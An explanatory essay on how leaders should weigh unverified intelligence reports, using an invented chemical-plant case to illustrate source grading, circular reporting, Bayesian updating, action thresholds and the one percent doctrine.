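# How Decision-Makers Weigh Unverified Intelligence Reports, from Wartime Source Grading to Reports about AI Developers

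## How a source's claim reaches a decision-maker

Intelligence is information that government agencies collect, often in secret, and then check and interpret for decision-makers. Presidents, ministers and generals rarely see it in its original form. They read a short document, or hear an official describe one, after several people have shortened or reworded each claim. Even if nobody has been able to verify the claims, decision-makers still have to choose whether to act or wait. That choice is about equally difficult whether the claims concern a chemical plant abroad or a company that trains AI systems.

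An invented case shows the route a claim takes. A freight broker named Davit meets a foreign intelligence officer in a hotel. Davit's cousin, a gate guard at a chemical plant in Tarsk, has told him that men in sealed suits have been working since March in Hall 4, behind a new fence. The cousin thinks they are making nerve agent. Davit belongs to an exile party that wants foreign governments to move against the regime, and he has asked the officer for visas for his family.

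### The collecting officer and the raw report

The officer writes up the meeting that night: "Source states that Hall 4 at Tarsk has produced nerve agent since March." This is a raw report, a single claim as an agency collected it from a source, before analysts have weighed it against other information. The report is already stronger than what Davit said. His cousin saw suits and a fence and guessed that the hall made nerve agent, and Davit himself saw nothing. Nobody has lied, but the officer may not know that people who handle concentrated pesticide also wear sealed suits, and a tired person condensing an hour's talk into one line can easily write down a guess as a fact.

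In his 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons programmes, Lord Butler said an agency should ask whether everyone along such a chain has quoted the informant properly, whether the informant could know what he claims to know and understands it, and whether he wants money or wants to please (edited text in The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD*, 2004). Butler calls this work validation. Much of it concerns source reliability, or how far an agency can trust a source given his record, access and motives. Information credibility is a separate judgment of how believable a particular claim is, whoever made it. Davit may have been right nine times about shipping and still be wrong about chemistry. Some services record the two judgments as a letter and a number.

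*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common rules for US intelligence agencies, provides for a "source descriptor". This is a brief note on anything that affects the quality of a source, such as access, motivation or possible bias. In the Tarsk case, a good descriptor of Davit would mention the party, the visas and the cousin who is his subsource. Those details would also help an enemy identify him, so the people who run informants have a reason to withhold them. Early in 2004 Jami Miscik, the CIA's head of analysis, described in a speech the findings of an internal review of the agency's prewar reporting on Iraq. Analysts had not even known about some sources' links to exile organisations, according to officials who spoke anonymously to The New York Times (2004). The review also found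 that some information attributed to a "reliable" source had come from what Miscik, as quoted by the newspaper, called "a subsource about whom we know little".

### The analyst and the assessment

The analyst who covers Tarsk now has three items: the officer's report, a satellite photograph of tanker lorries outside Hall 4, and a report from an allied service. The allied service's informant, "a businessman with contacts in the chemical industry", also describes nerve agent at the plant.

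The businessman in the allied report is Davit, who has been talking to the allied service too. The allied report therefore doesn't corroborate his claim, because corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the first one. This is circular reporting, in which one original claim returns by several routes and readers mistake it for independent confirmation. The photograph is independent of Davit, but it supports only the claim that Hall 4 is busy, and tankers would also visit a pesticide line. Mistaking the businessman for a second source is realistic, since Miscik's review found cases in which a single source was described in different ways, which made it easier for an analyst to believe that a second source had confirmed the first.

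The analyst uses this material to build an assessment, a judgment of what is true or likely based on reports and assumptions. She might assume, for example, that the regime wants to rebuild its chemical arsenal. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) tells American analysts to keep information, assumptions and judgments clearly separate, and to explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. Butler warned that analysts who don't do this may apply uneven standards of proof. An analyst who expects nerve agent will accept Davit's story but scrutinize a report of weedkiller. Butler also rejected the belief that intelligence from a single source is always suspect. One engineer who works inside Hall 4 would be a better source than a dozen cousins of guards.

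Davit's claim is at this point unverified, which means that nobody has established whether it is true. If an inspector later finds a weedkiller line or nerve agent in Hall 4, that will show whether the claim was true all along. Davit's wish for visas does not affect what the hall produces. A reader who takes "unverified" to mean "probably untrue" adds a judgment that no analyst made.

The probability that a claim is true is also distinct from analytic confidence, which is how well the quality and quantity of the evidence support that probability. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of nerve agent at Tarsk at 50 percent, based on Davit's word and a photograph. Her colleague gives the same estimate for another plant after a year of conflicting evidence from soil samples, intercepted orders and two engineers inside. Her confidence should be much lower than his, because one more telephone call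 could move her estimate to 10 or 90 percent but would barely change his.

ODNI sets standard terms for likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55. To avoid confusion, it also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The Tarsk assessment therefore needs two sentences: "There is a roughly even chance that Hall 4 is making nerve agent. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests mainly on one second-hand source."

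### The summary

The leader receives an intelligence summary and will probably never read those two sentences. The summary is a short document that compiles several reports for a reader who will not see the originals.

Summaries exist partly because leaders lack time. A National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of American assessment, can run to 90 pages, and Tarsk is one of many subjects that day. Summaries also protect people. If the regime learned that the story came from a guard with a cousin abroad, it would have only a few guards to question. Agencies therefore write versions that reveal less. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) covers "tearlines", passages that an agency can detach from a secret report and share more widely, and calls for them to be written at the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods. An earlier directive,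 ODNI's *ICD 208*, called for less secret versions to keep giving readers some insight, "to the extent possible", into the quality of the sources. That qualification matters a great deal here, because most of the facts that would lead a reader to discount Davit would also expose him.

The American sourcing rules allow such losses. An overall statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources is "strongly encouraged" but not required. Agencies may alter the source notes in less secret copies, or cut them if necessary, and they remove the notes from anything they publish. When a crisis leaves no time for full notes, analysts may send the document without them and reissue it with them within 30 days, by which time the leader may well have acted.

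The item on Tarsk, headlined "Regime resumes nerve agent production", reads, "Several sources indicate that the plant at Tarsk is probably making nerve agent." It describes a single source, Davit, as "several sources" and changes an even chance to "probably". It also omits the low confidence and the dissent of a chemist at another agency, who thinks that Hall 4 makes weedkiller. ODNI requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to their readers' attention, but a one-sentence item has little room for them.

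Headlines and apparent agreement between sources have both distorted intelligence in practice. A US presidential commission wrote that "attention-grabbing headlines" and constant repetition in the daily briefs on Iraq had made a handful of sources look like a large number that confirmed one another (quoted in White House, 2005). A summary for the public leaves out even more. Butler found that when British officials turned their secret assessments into a published dossier in 2002, the dossier omitted the warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The public had no way of knowing about these warnings, which ministers had received.

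### The briefing

The next morning an official talks the leader through the summary. "So they've started again?" the leader asks. "That's what our sources are telling us," the official answers, and moves on to the next item. Their exchange leaves out the last remaining hedge, "probably", and the official's tone and choice of what to mention first add emphasis that may not appear in any document.

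The officials who brief an American president also carry his comments and questions back to the agencies, as Riehle (2025) describes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* A leader who asks about Tarsk on Monday is likely to get another item on Tarsk on Tuesday. If that item relies on the same cousin, the leader has heard the claim twice and learned nothing new, though it may not feel that way.

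A claim can also lose force on its way up, or arrive intact and change nothing. In October 1990 an American estimate forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Riehle considers the estimate well written and accurate, but says it had little effect on policy. He cites a study by Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles, who found that officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and that two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not want to accept the conclusion. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer argues that decision-makers differ widely in their ability to turn a statement such as "we assess with high confidence" into a plan, and that this is a common reason correct warnings fail. He has spent his career on the side that writes the warnings, which may incline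 him to blame the readers.

### Evidence about these decisions, and the trouble with case studies

Several kinds of evidence bear on how leaders treat reports like the one on Tarsk. Theory can show what a reader should do, but only once someone has estimated the probability that the report is true and how bad each possible error would be. In experiments, researchers give different groups the same text with one feature changed, such as a confidence label. This isolates the feature's effect, but the participants aren't facing a possible war. Accuracy records compare forecasts with events, but the forecasts must be clear enough to score, and a count of right and wrong forecasts leaves out events that nobody forecast. Riehle cites a 1951 British review that marked most of the assessments it examined as correct, although the committee that wrote them had completely missed the North Korean attack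 the year before. Investigators in official inquiries can read the secret papers and question the people involved. Researchers also compare cases to find what a number of episodes have in common.

Inquiries and case comparisons are the richest of these, but people usually choose the cases because they ended badly. Suppose that over ten years an agency sends its leader 100 alarming reports, each as thinly supported as Davit's, and that ten of them prove true and end in disaster. A historian who studies those ten disasters will find that a warning preceded every one. The leader, who receives all 100 reports without knowing which ten are true, needs to know how often such reports prove true, which is 10 times in 100.

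Successes are harder to find, because a warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right. Riehle writes that an Estonian commander, General Martin Herem, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the chief's job description. If the chief raises the alarm and the army mobilises, the enemy may decide not to attack, and people will then blame the chief for a false alarm. A selection of cases can also over-represent successes. Butler's review also covered the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, together with Libya, Iran and North Korea, and judged all four to be success stories to some degree. It conceded that this was partly inevitable, since it had chosen cases that could be discussed because intelligence had helped to expose them.

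Someone reading about a past case usually knows how it ended, and that knowledge can make the ending seem to have been more likely. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, collected experiments on this hindsight bias in a chapter that the CIA (1999) published. In one, people read a 150-word account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Other groups were told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate. Across six such experiments, with 547 people, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the ending made little difference.

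People also tend to misremember their own forecasts once they learn what happened. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, 119 students estimated the chances of various results. When researchers asked them to recall those estimates three to six months later, 84 percent remembered giving higher figures than they actually had for events they believed had happened. Heuer ran a small version of the experiment with working analysts and acknowledged that the results were not clear-cut, though they leaned the same way. *Why Bad Things Happen*, a text on the psychology of analysis that the CIA has made public, adds that critics who know the outcome also overestimate how well they would have done.

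Heuer doubted that anyone could overcome hindsight bias, but he suggested that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome, had it happened, would have been predictable from the same information. The US National Academies are more hopeful, and point to a procedure by the psychologist Hal Arkes that helped physicians make better use of what they knew.

Overreaction is a response stronger, broader or earlier than the evidence and stakes justified when the leader chose it, and underreaction is one that was weaker, narrower or later. Both definitions refer to the time of the decision to guard against hindsight. A leader who orders an evacuation around Tarsk has not overreacted merely because Hall 4 turns out to make weedkiller. To judge the order, an investigator needs every version of the papers as they stood that day. ODNI requires agencies to keep the fully sourced document on file along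 with the cut-down versions, so the investigator should be able to establish whether the leader read "several sources" on a morning when the analyst had only one.

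## When a doubtful report justifies action

The leader who has just heard about Tarsk must decide whether to act on a claim that may well be false. The decision depends on how probable the claim is given the report, and on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or from ignoring a real threat. Even rough estimates of these can make the decision much easier.

### How far a report should move an estimate

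Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described the CIA's research on Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the report arrived. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if its claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose one in twenty plants like the one at Tarsk makes nerve agent. The prior probability is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If Davit's report is six times as likely to reach the agency when Hall 4 is making nerve agent as when it isn't, the revised odds are 6 to 19. That is 6 chances in 25, or 24 percent. The report has raised the probability almost fivefold, but the claim is still about three times as likely to be false as true.

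The analyst put the chance at 50 percent. To reach that from a prior of 5 percent, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, and her photograph of the tankers adds little. Perhaps she started from a higher prior. The same report would raise a prior of 20 percent to 60 percent, and a prior of 1 percent to about 6 percent. Two analysts who agree entirely about Davit may therefore still disagree about Tarsk because they started from different priors.

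Analysts have to estimate these numbers themselves, and critics of the method objected that they would never agree on them. According to Zlotnick, its supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, only less openly. He also cited findings that people are better at judging one item of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from a whole file, which is a reason to combine their judgments by arithmetic.

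Suppose three reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of six. Whether they are independent depends on whether the allied service's businessman is someone other than Davit. If they are independent, the leader's agency can multiply the odds by six three times, which raises them to 216 to 19, a probability of about 92 percent. If all three repeat what Davit said, the second and third would have arrived whatever was in Hall 4, so they don't change the odds and the probability stays at 24 percent.

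This is why *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how agencies can draw knowledge from human informants, emphasizes tracing each report back through everyone who passed it on. It also gives an example of how strong the evidence from independent agreement can be. An officer asks a man for a seven-digit code, and the man, who has forgotten it, blurts out a number he thinks is worthless. A second man, who has never spoken to the first, blurts out the same number. The chance of that happening by luck is one in ten million. The officer still has to rule out that both men know the number from somewhere else, such as a taxi company's telephone number, or that somebody coached them.

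### Sources who would say it anyway

Davit has his own reasons for raising an alarm. If they would have led him to tell the same story whatever was in Hall 4, his report is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is one and the probability stays at the original 5 percent. The same is true of a deceiver whom a hostile service has sent with a script. Discovering that a source lied doesn't lower the probability below 5 percent, unless the lie reveals something about the plant.

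In practice the officer will not know whether Davit is a fabricator. Suppose that an honest Davit would report nerve agent 60 percent of the time if it were there and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, while a fabricator would always report it. If there is a 10 percent chance that Davit is a fabricator, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 3.4, and the probability of nerve agent falls from 24 percent to 15. If there is a 50 percent chance that he is a fabricator, the probability of nerve agent is only 7 percent. Even modest suspicion about a source therefore makes his report much weaker evidence, because fabricators supply so many of the false reports.

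Adding more sources with the same motive does not fix this. The losing side in a civil war usually wants a foreign power to join in. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of the Maronite Christians who assured Israel's Mossad before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon that Lebanese would welcome the Israelis as liberators. Ten Maronites who had never met might have told the same story, because they all had the same reason to.

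Analysts also misjudge single reports by counting the prior twice. Zlotnick imagined an analyst in 1962 who doubts Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana because he cannot believe that Moscow would do anything so foolish. His low prior already includes that doubt, and he counts it again when he marks down the witnesses. Habits like this can keep new reports from changing an estimate much, as when Israeli intelligence disregarded human sources who warned of Egypt's attack in 1973. People also find a detailed story more convincing, although each added detail makes a lone source's story less probable. Iraq, for example, could not have been more likely to have weapons laboratories on lorries than to have weapons programmes of any kind.

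Alarming evidence may also have a likelihood ratio close to one. In another of Zlotnick's examples, a large country threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. An analyst might already have concluded that the large country would either invade or bully its neighbour by every means short of invasion. Troop movements would be likely in both cases, so they would do little to show which was coming, even if they looked like proof in hindsight after an invasion.

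### The action threshold

Weather forecasters have long used a simple model to decide when a warning is worth heeding. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, and assume that acting prevents the loss completely. A leader who acts pays C whether or not the threat is real. One who ignores the report loses L with probability p, which is an average cost of p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or

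p > C/L

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated the action threshold, the probability above which acting is worthwhile, for the villagers in Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, running up the hill costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. They should therefore run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though at that probability there will be no wolf on nine out of ten runs.

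Suppose that evacuating the towns around Tarsk would cause 20 units of harm, and a release of nerve agent on people who are still there would cause 100. Evacuation is then justified if the claim has more than a 20 percent chance of being true. A leader who can only act or ignore the claim should therefore evacuate at 24 percent, even though the claim is probably false.

Most actions prevent only a fraction e of the loss, which raises the threshold for acting to C/(e × L). An evacuation that reaches half the people is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40 percent, so at 24 percent the leader should not order it. If it would reach a fifth of them or fewer, it is never worthwhile. An action can also create dangers, which should be counted in C. Bombing Hall 4, for example, might release the agent the leader fears.

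The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, which may not be what a leader cares about most. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compared minimising average losses with avoiding very large total losses. He simulated 30 days on which a hazard had a 1 in 30 chance of striking each day and protection cost a tenth as much as the damage. Average losses were lowest when the forecaster warned on 8 percent of the harmless days, but warning on 23 percent was better for limiting the worst totals. A government that could not survive one disaster therefore has a reason to tolerate more false alarms than C/L implies. However, Stephenson's events were independent and equally likely each day, unlike the actions of hostile governments.

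### Checking first

A leader can often check a report for less than it would cost to evacuate, for example by sending an inspector or asking the allied service who its businessman is. Suppose a check costs 1 and always gives the right answer, but a real threat has a 10 percent chance of striking before the check ends. If the check finds nerve agent in time, the leader evacuates.

| Choice | Cost if the threat is real (24%) | Cost if it is not (76%) | Expected cost |
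|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Check first | 1 + (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 20) = 29 | 1 | 7.72 |

The expected cost of checking is well under half that of either alternative, because checking spares the leader an evacuation in the 76 percent of cases where Hall 4 makes weedkiller. The result also depends fairly little on the exact numbers. With these costs, checking is the best choice for any probability of a real threat between about 1.4 and 68 percent, so the decision would be the same at 50 percent as at 24. At 24 percent, checking is better than acting unless the chance of a strike during the check reaches about 74 percent. Even if the inspector missed one real threat in four, the expected cost of checking would rise only to about 12.

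A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision, and analytic confidence helps the leader judge whether it could. The leader should ask for another telephone call about Tarsk, where the analyst's confidence is low, but probably not for one about the plant that her colleague has studied for a year, even though both estimates are 50 percent.

A leader who can reverse an action has less need to choose between acting and checking. Suppose that the first few days of the evacuation cost 5, and that the remaining 15 is incurred only if the threat proves real. Evacuating at once, checking, and sending everyone home if the check finds weedkiller has an expected cost of 9.6. That is more than the 7.72 for checking first, but the towns are empty if the agent escapes during the check. Once the chance of a strike during the check passes about 20 percent, evacuating provisionally has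 the lower expected cost. A government cannot undo a bombing, but it can lift an order that takes an AI model offline, such as the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models.

Reversible actions still cause losses while they last. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed northern European airspace. They began reopening it in stages five days later, after changing how they measured the ash. *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) reports that average daily flights fell by more than 80 percent and the industry lost over $1.7 billion, and it counts the closure as an overreaction. Irreversibility can also favour acting early, since deaths that occur while officials wait for a better report cannot be undone.

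### The one percent doctrine

Some officials have argued that a leader should disregard probability when the possible loss is large enough. In November 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney heard about a meeting in Kandahar that August between Osama bin Laden and Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former Pakistani nuclear official. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that Mahmood's organisation once offered Libya help with nuclear weapons, and Cheney's advisers began to discuss how likely it was that he had made al-Qaida a similar offer. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, cited in Jeremy Waldron's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books (2008), Cheney replied that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...".

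A one percent threshold is correct when the loss would be a hundred times the cost of acting, and a nuclear explosion in a city is far more than a hundred times worse than most things a government might do about Mahmood. Cheney's rule goes wrong by treating a one percent chance "as a certainty". A leader should be willing to spend up to 100 to prevent a certain loss of 100, but only up to 1 to prevent a one percent chance of the same loss. If the chance at Tarsk were one percent, the leader would, under Cheney's rule, spend 20 on an evacuation to avoid an expected loss of 1.

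The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book Waldron was reviewing, objects that Cheney's rule gives too little weight to the downsides of the response. He uses "substitute risks" to mean hazards created by efforts to avoid other hazards. Waldron applies this idea to Iraq, where the invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and an occupation that left the United States unable to use force elsewhere. In a hypothetical case from City Journal's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, closing America's borders because a cargo ship might carry a nuclear weapon could cause thousands of deaths by deepening poverty abroad.

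A rule that looks only at worst cases is hard to follow because every action has a worst case, and so does inaction. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against grave harm, rules out every course, including doing nothing. Anyone who gets an answer from the principle has probably left out some of the dangers. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, found that the Bush administration had defended preventive war in nearly the same words that environmentalists use for precaution, while citing incomplete science as a reason not to act on climate change. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* offers an explanation, which is that when risks are very uncertain, people's existing political preferences are likely to determine their choice.

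Defenders of early action have serious replies. Deterrence works poorly against suicide attackers who have no territory to threaten, and a government that waits for proof may get it, as President Bush put it in 2002, "in the form of a mushroom cloud". Stern and Wiener, who criticise the policy, accept that the risk from Iraq might have looked bad enough beforehand to warrant precaution despite the high chance of error. Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter argued for a collective duty to keep the worst weapons from rulers whom nobody at home can restrain. John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, wanted a country's right of self-defence to rest on a cost-benefit test that weighs the probability and consequences of an attack against the effectiveness and costs of preventing it. Yoo's test is close to the threshold for partly effective action. It permits attacks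 on quite doubtful evidence, but unlike Cheney's rule, it could also forbid one.

According to City Journal, Sunstein himself concedes that averting the worst case can make sense when nobody can estimate a probability. That concession doesn't cover Cheney's case, because his advisers had a named scientist, a known meeting and an informant's story to investigate.

Two further answers concern who decides and how well they judge their own abilities. A panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 accepted that preventive force might sometimes be justified, but held that a state should take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused and the threat was not imminent, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to reconsider force later. In the terms used for Tarsk, the panel assumed that a strike during the check was unlikely. Its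 critics feared that this assumption might fail for a hidden weapon. The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, argued for a rule against preventive wars on the ground that people know little and overrate their own abilities. He acknowledged that the consequences of staying out are also uncertain, but maintained that the two cases are not really symmetrical. Overrating one's abilities does bias the calculation toward action. Leaders who do so underestimate the harm and difficulty of acting and overestimate its effectiveness, so they act when the threat is too unlikely to justify it.

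The more harmful half of Cheney's remark is the other one, that the matter was not about "our analysis, or finding a preponderance of evidence". A one percent chance of a nuclear attack easily justifies an urgent investigation, and may well justify watching Mahmood, questioning him and guarding ports. These measures are modest, and several would change the estimated probability of an attack. But an official who has stopped asking about probability has no reason to prefer them to a war.

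### False alarms and the next warning

Low thresholds produce many false alarms, and people who have evacuated for nothing may stay at home next time. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the threshold model by making the share of people who obey a warning fall as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100 percent occurs equally often, and the share who obey equals the threshold at which the forecaster warns. If the burden of acting is very small compared with the loss, the standard rule puts the threshold near zero, but in this version it should be about 58 percent. The British Met Office used 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the standard rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

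However, they assumed the public's impatience rather than measuring it. The benefit of a higher threshold also varies widely in their model. When protection costs a hundredth as much as the damage, high-probability forecasts are frequent and users are mildly impatient, a higher threshold cuts average costs by more than half. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very impatient, the situation that most resembles warnings of war, it saves less than 5 percent.

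The villagers in the fable gave up too soon, treating two or three false alarms as proof against the boy. If he had cried wolf only when he saw a 10 percent chance of a wolf, his first three alarms would all have been false 73 percent of the time, and his first ten about 35 percent of the time. If he had cried wolf at random, on a hill where wolves came one day in a hundred, his first three would all have been false 97 percent of the time. Three false alarms are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from a boy who cries wolf at random as from a careful one, so they are weak evidence about him.

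If an intelligence chief holds back every report below 60 percent to keep the leader's trust, the leader will never hear about Tarsk at 24 percent, where a check that takes few resources is by far the best move. Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters state the probability and let whoever bears the consequences set the threshold. A chief who says "one chance in four" about four reports, three of which turn out to be false, has done the job well. If the chief had said "they've started again" each time, he or she would seem to have been wrong three times, and the leader couldn't tell from those words whether the chief ever had good grounds.

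### How governments get it wrong

Meyer sorts actual errors by whether a government misjudged the threat, responded out of proportion to it, or acted at the wrong time. He too judges a government by the knowledge and means it had at the time. His table, simplified here, classifies six cases, and some appear more than once because a government can make several mistakes about the same threat.

| What the government misjudged | Underreaction | Overreaction |
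|---|---|---|
| Probability of the threat | Too low: 9/11, Ukraine 2014 | Too high: ash cloud 2010 |
| Severity of the threat | Too low: 9/11, financial crisis 2008 | Too high: swine flu 2009 |
| Scope of the response | Too narrow: financial crisis 2008 | Too broad: Iraq 2003, ash cloud 2010 |
| Scale of the response | Too small: Ukraine 2014 | Too large: Iraq 2003, swine flu 2009 |
| Timing | Too late | Too early |

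Swine flu shows why probability and severity need separate rows. The World Health Organization correctly forecast that the virus would spread, but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu. Meyer uses "scope" to mean whether a response backfires or creates new dangers, and "scale" to mean how many resources it consumes. Timing interacts with the other factors. Between six months and a few hours before an attack, a government's evidence goes from poor to good while its options go from many to few. Meyer points out that the usual advice to gather more information before deciding makes late action more likely.

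Meyer proposes three causes that can lead a government to overreact or underreact to a threat. First, officials may apply the lessons of a recent, vivid episode to a threat that only resembles it. American central bankers, for example, expected to handle a housing crash as they had handled the collapse of technology shares in 2001. Second, each institution may consider only the kind of danger it is responsible for. Health officials who planned for swine flu gave too little thought to the economic cost of their precautions, and before 9/11 neither the FBI nor the CIA fully covered foreign terrorists inside the United States. Third, officials may badly want a particular answer. The planners of the Iraq invasion overstated the danger of leaving Saddam Hussein in power by assuming the worst, and wishful thinking about what would follow his removal led them to understate the harm an invasion could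 do.

Meyer himself describes these as hypotheses from pilot studies. He chose the six cases partly because the news media already treated them as possible fiascos, and he did not compare them with cases in which governments responded well, where silos and vivid memories may be just as common. His findings on silos are also uneven. He describes how Pentagon planning for Iraq shut out the State Department's knowledge of sectarian violence, yet rates silos as insignificant in that case.

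## Grading sources and information, and tests of the grades

To decide how far Davit's report should change an estimate, an analyst needs to know how good a source he is and how well his claim fits what else the agency knows. Many services record these two judgments as a letter and a number, taken from a system called the Admiralty Code or the NATO system. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who tested the system on working analysts, trace it to the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty during the Second World War. The US Army had published its own version by 1951, and NATO still uses the system.

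### The letter and the number

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) sets out the definitions of these labels. A source gets an A if it has a history of complete reliability and the officer has no reason to doubt its authenticity, trustworthiness or competence. B, C and D indicate increasing doubt about a source that has still supplied valid information, and E indicates a history of invalid information. The number depends on how well the claim fits the agency's other information. A claim that independent sources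 confirm gets a 1. An unconfirmed claim gets a 2 if it is consistent with the other information, a 3 if it agrees with some of it, and a 5 if the other information contradicts it.

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, although they look like the worst grades because they come last in their columns. The US Army's manual, as quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*, describes an F source as one who "may or may not be reliable". An officer who treats F as a kind of E will discard the first report from every new source, including an engineer who walks into an embassy with photographs of Hall 4. A better approach is to judge a new source by how others have turned out. If a third of new sources prove to be fabricators, the officer can use one third in the calculation as the chance that this one is too.

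Grades 4 and 6 overlap. In Icard's version, 4 is for a possible but unconfirmed claim on a subject about which the agency has no other information. In NATO's 2003 wording, 6 is for a completely new claim that offers no basis for comparison. An officer who hears something that nobody has ever reported could reasonably choose either grade, and choosing 4 would label the claim doubtful merely because it is new.

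Under NATO doctrine, officers should judge the source and the claim independently. The source's reliability still bears on whether he is right, but separate grades let the reader count it only once. For example, a report with a likelihood ratio of six should raise the reader's estimate that the claim is true from 20 percent to 60. If the officer has already raised the claim's grade because the source is good, the reader starts from 60 percent, counts the source again and arrives at 90.

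The labels do little to prevent this. An officer could write "probably true" before or after considering who made the claim, and the reader cannot tell which.

### Three reports graded

The officer has real doubts about Davit because of his motives and gives him a C, though a colleague more impressed by his record might choose B. The photograph of tankers outside Hall 4 fits his story but also fits pesticide, so the officer gives the claim a 3 and sends the report forward as C3. If the officer had taken the allied service's businessman for an independent source, the grade would have been C1, and later readers would have believed that someone had confirmed the claim.

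Another report comes from a harbour pilot who has been accurate for ten years. He says that a submarine is unloading crates at the plant's jetty, where the agency's charts show two metres of water. The pilot keeps his A and the claim gets a 5, so the report is graded A5. An officer uncomfortable with that combination might settle on C3, but this would hide the most useful thing about the report, which is that a very good source has said something that looks impossible. Either the pilot has gone wrong in a way the agency should understand, or the charts are out of date, which the agency should check by finding out when the river was last dredged.

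Then the embassy receives an unsigned letter saying that a valve in Hall 4 failed on 3 May and that two workers died. Nobody knows who wrote it, and the agency has heard nothing else about an accident, so the report is F6. A week later the agency obtains hospital records showing that two men from the plant died on 4 May. The records don't mention a valve, so the claim is not confirmed, but it is now consistent with other information and the report becomes F2. The writer remains an F, because one plausible letter is too little to judge the writer's reliability.

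### Other ways of grading

Small differences between versions of the code can mislead someone who reads reports from several services. In the Army manual, a 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the claim, but in the NATO scale that Kelly and colleagues showed their analysts, it means "completely credible". A claim can be entirely believable before anyone has confirmed it, so a reader can't tell from a 1 alone whether a second source exists.

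British police forces use a scheme called 3x5x2, which differs more from NATO's. An officer marks the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, then gives the information one of five letters. These mark it as known directly to the source, known indirectly but corroborated, known only indirectly, known by unclear means, or suspected to be false. One of two further codes governs who may share the report. Numbers grade the source and letters grade the information, the reverse of NATO's system. The scheme is especially useful in a case like Tarsk, because Davit's report would carry the letter for indirect knowledge, showing readers that he was passing on what someone else had told him.

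American national assessments describe sources in words. The sourcing rules in Intelligence Community Directive 206 provide for a "source descriptor", which can include facts that no letter can convey, such as that Davit's cousin saw suits and a fence but never entered the hall. A description of a sentence or two is more likely than a grade of C3 to be cut when others shorten the document, but a reader who sees only C3 won't learn about the cousin.

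### How officers assign the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 gradings that American intelligence officers had made during field exercises. According to Icard's account of the results, the letter for the source and the number for the claim had the same rank, as in A1 or C3, in 608 gradings (87 percent). B2 alone accounted for 518, about three quarters of the total. Officers graded the source higher than the claim in 75 cases and lower in 12. More than half of the 36 possible combinations never appeared. No officer used A5 or gave an F source any number but 6. The pilot's submarine report and the updated letter about the valve would therefore both have needed grades that nobody used in the exercises.

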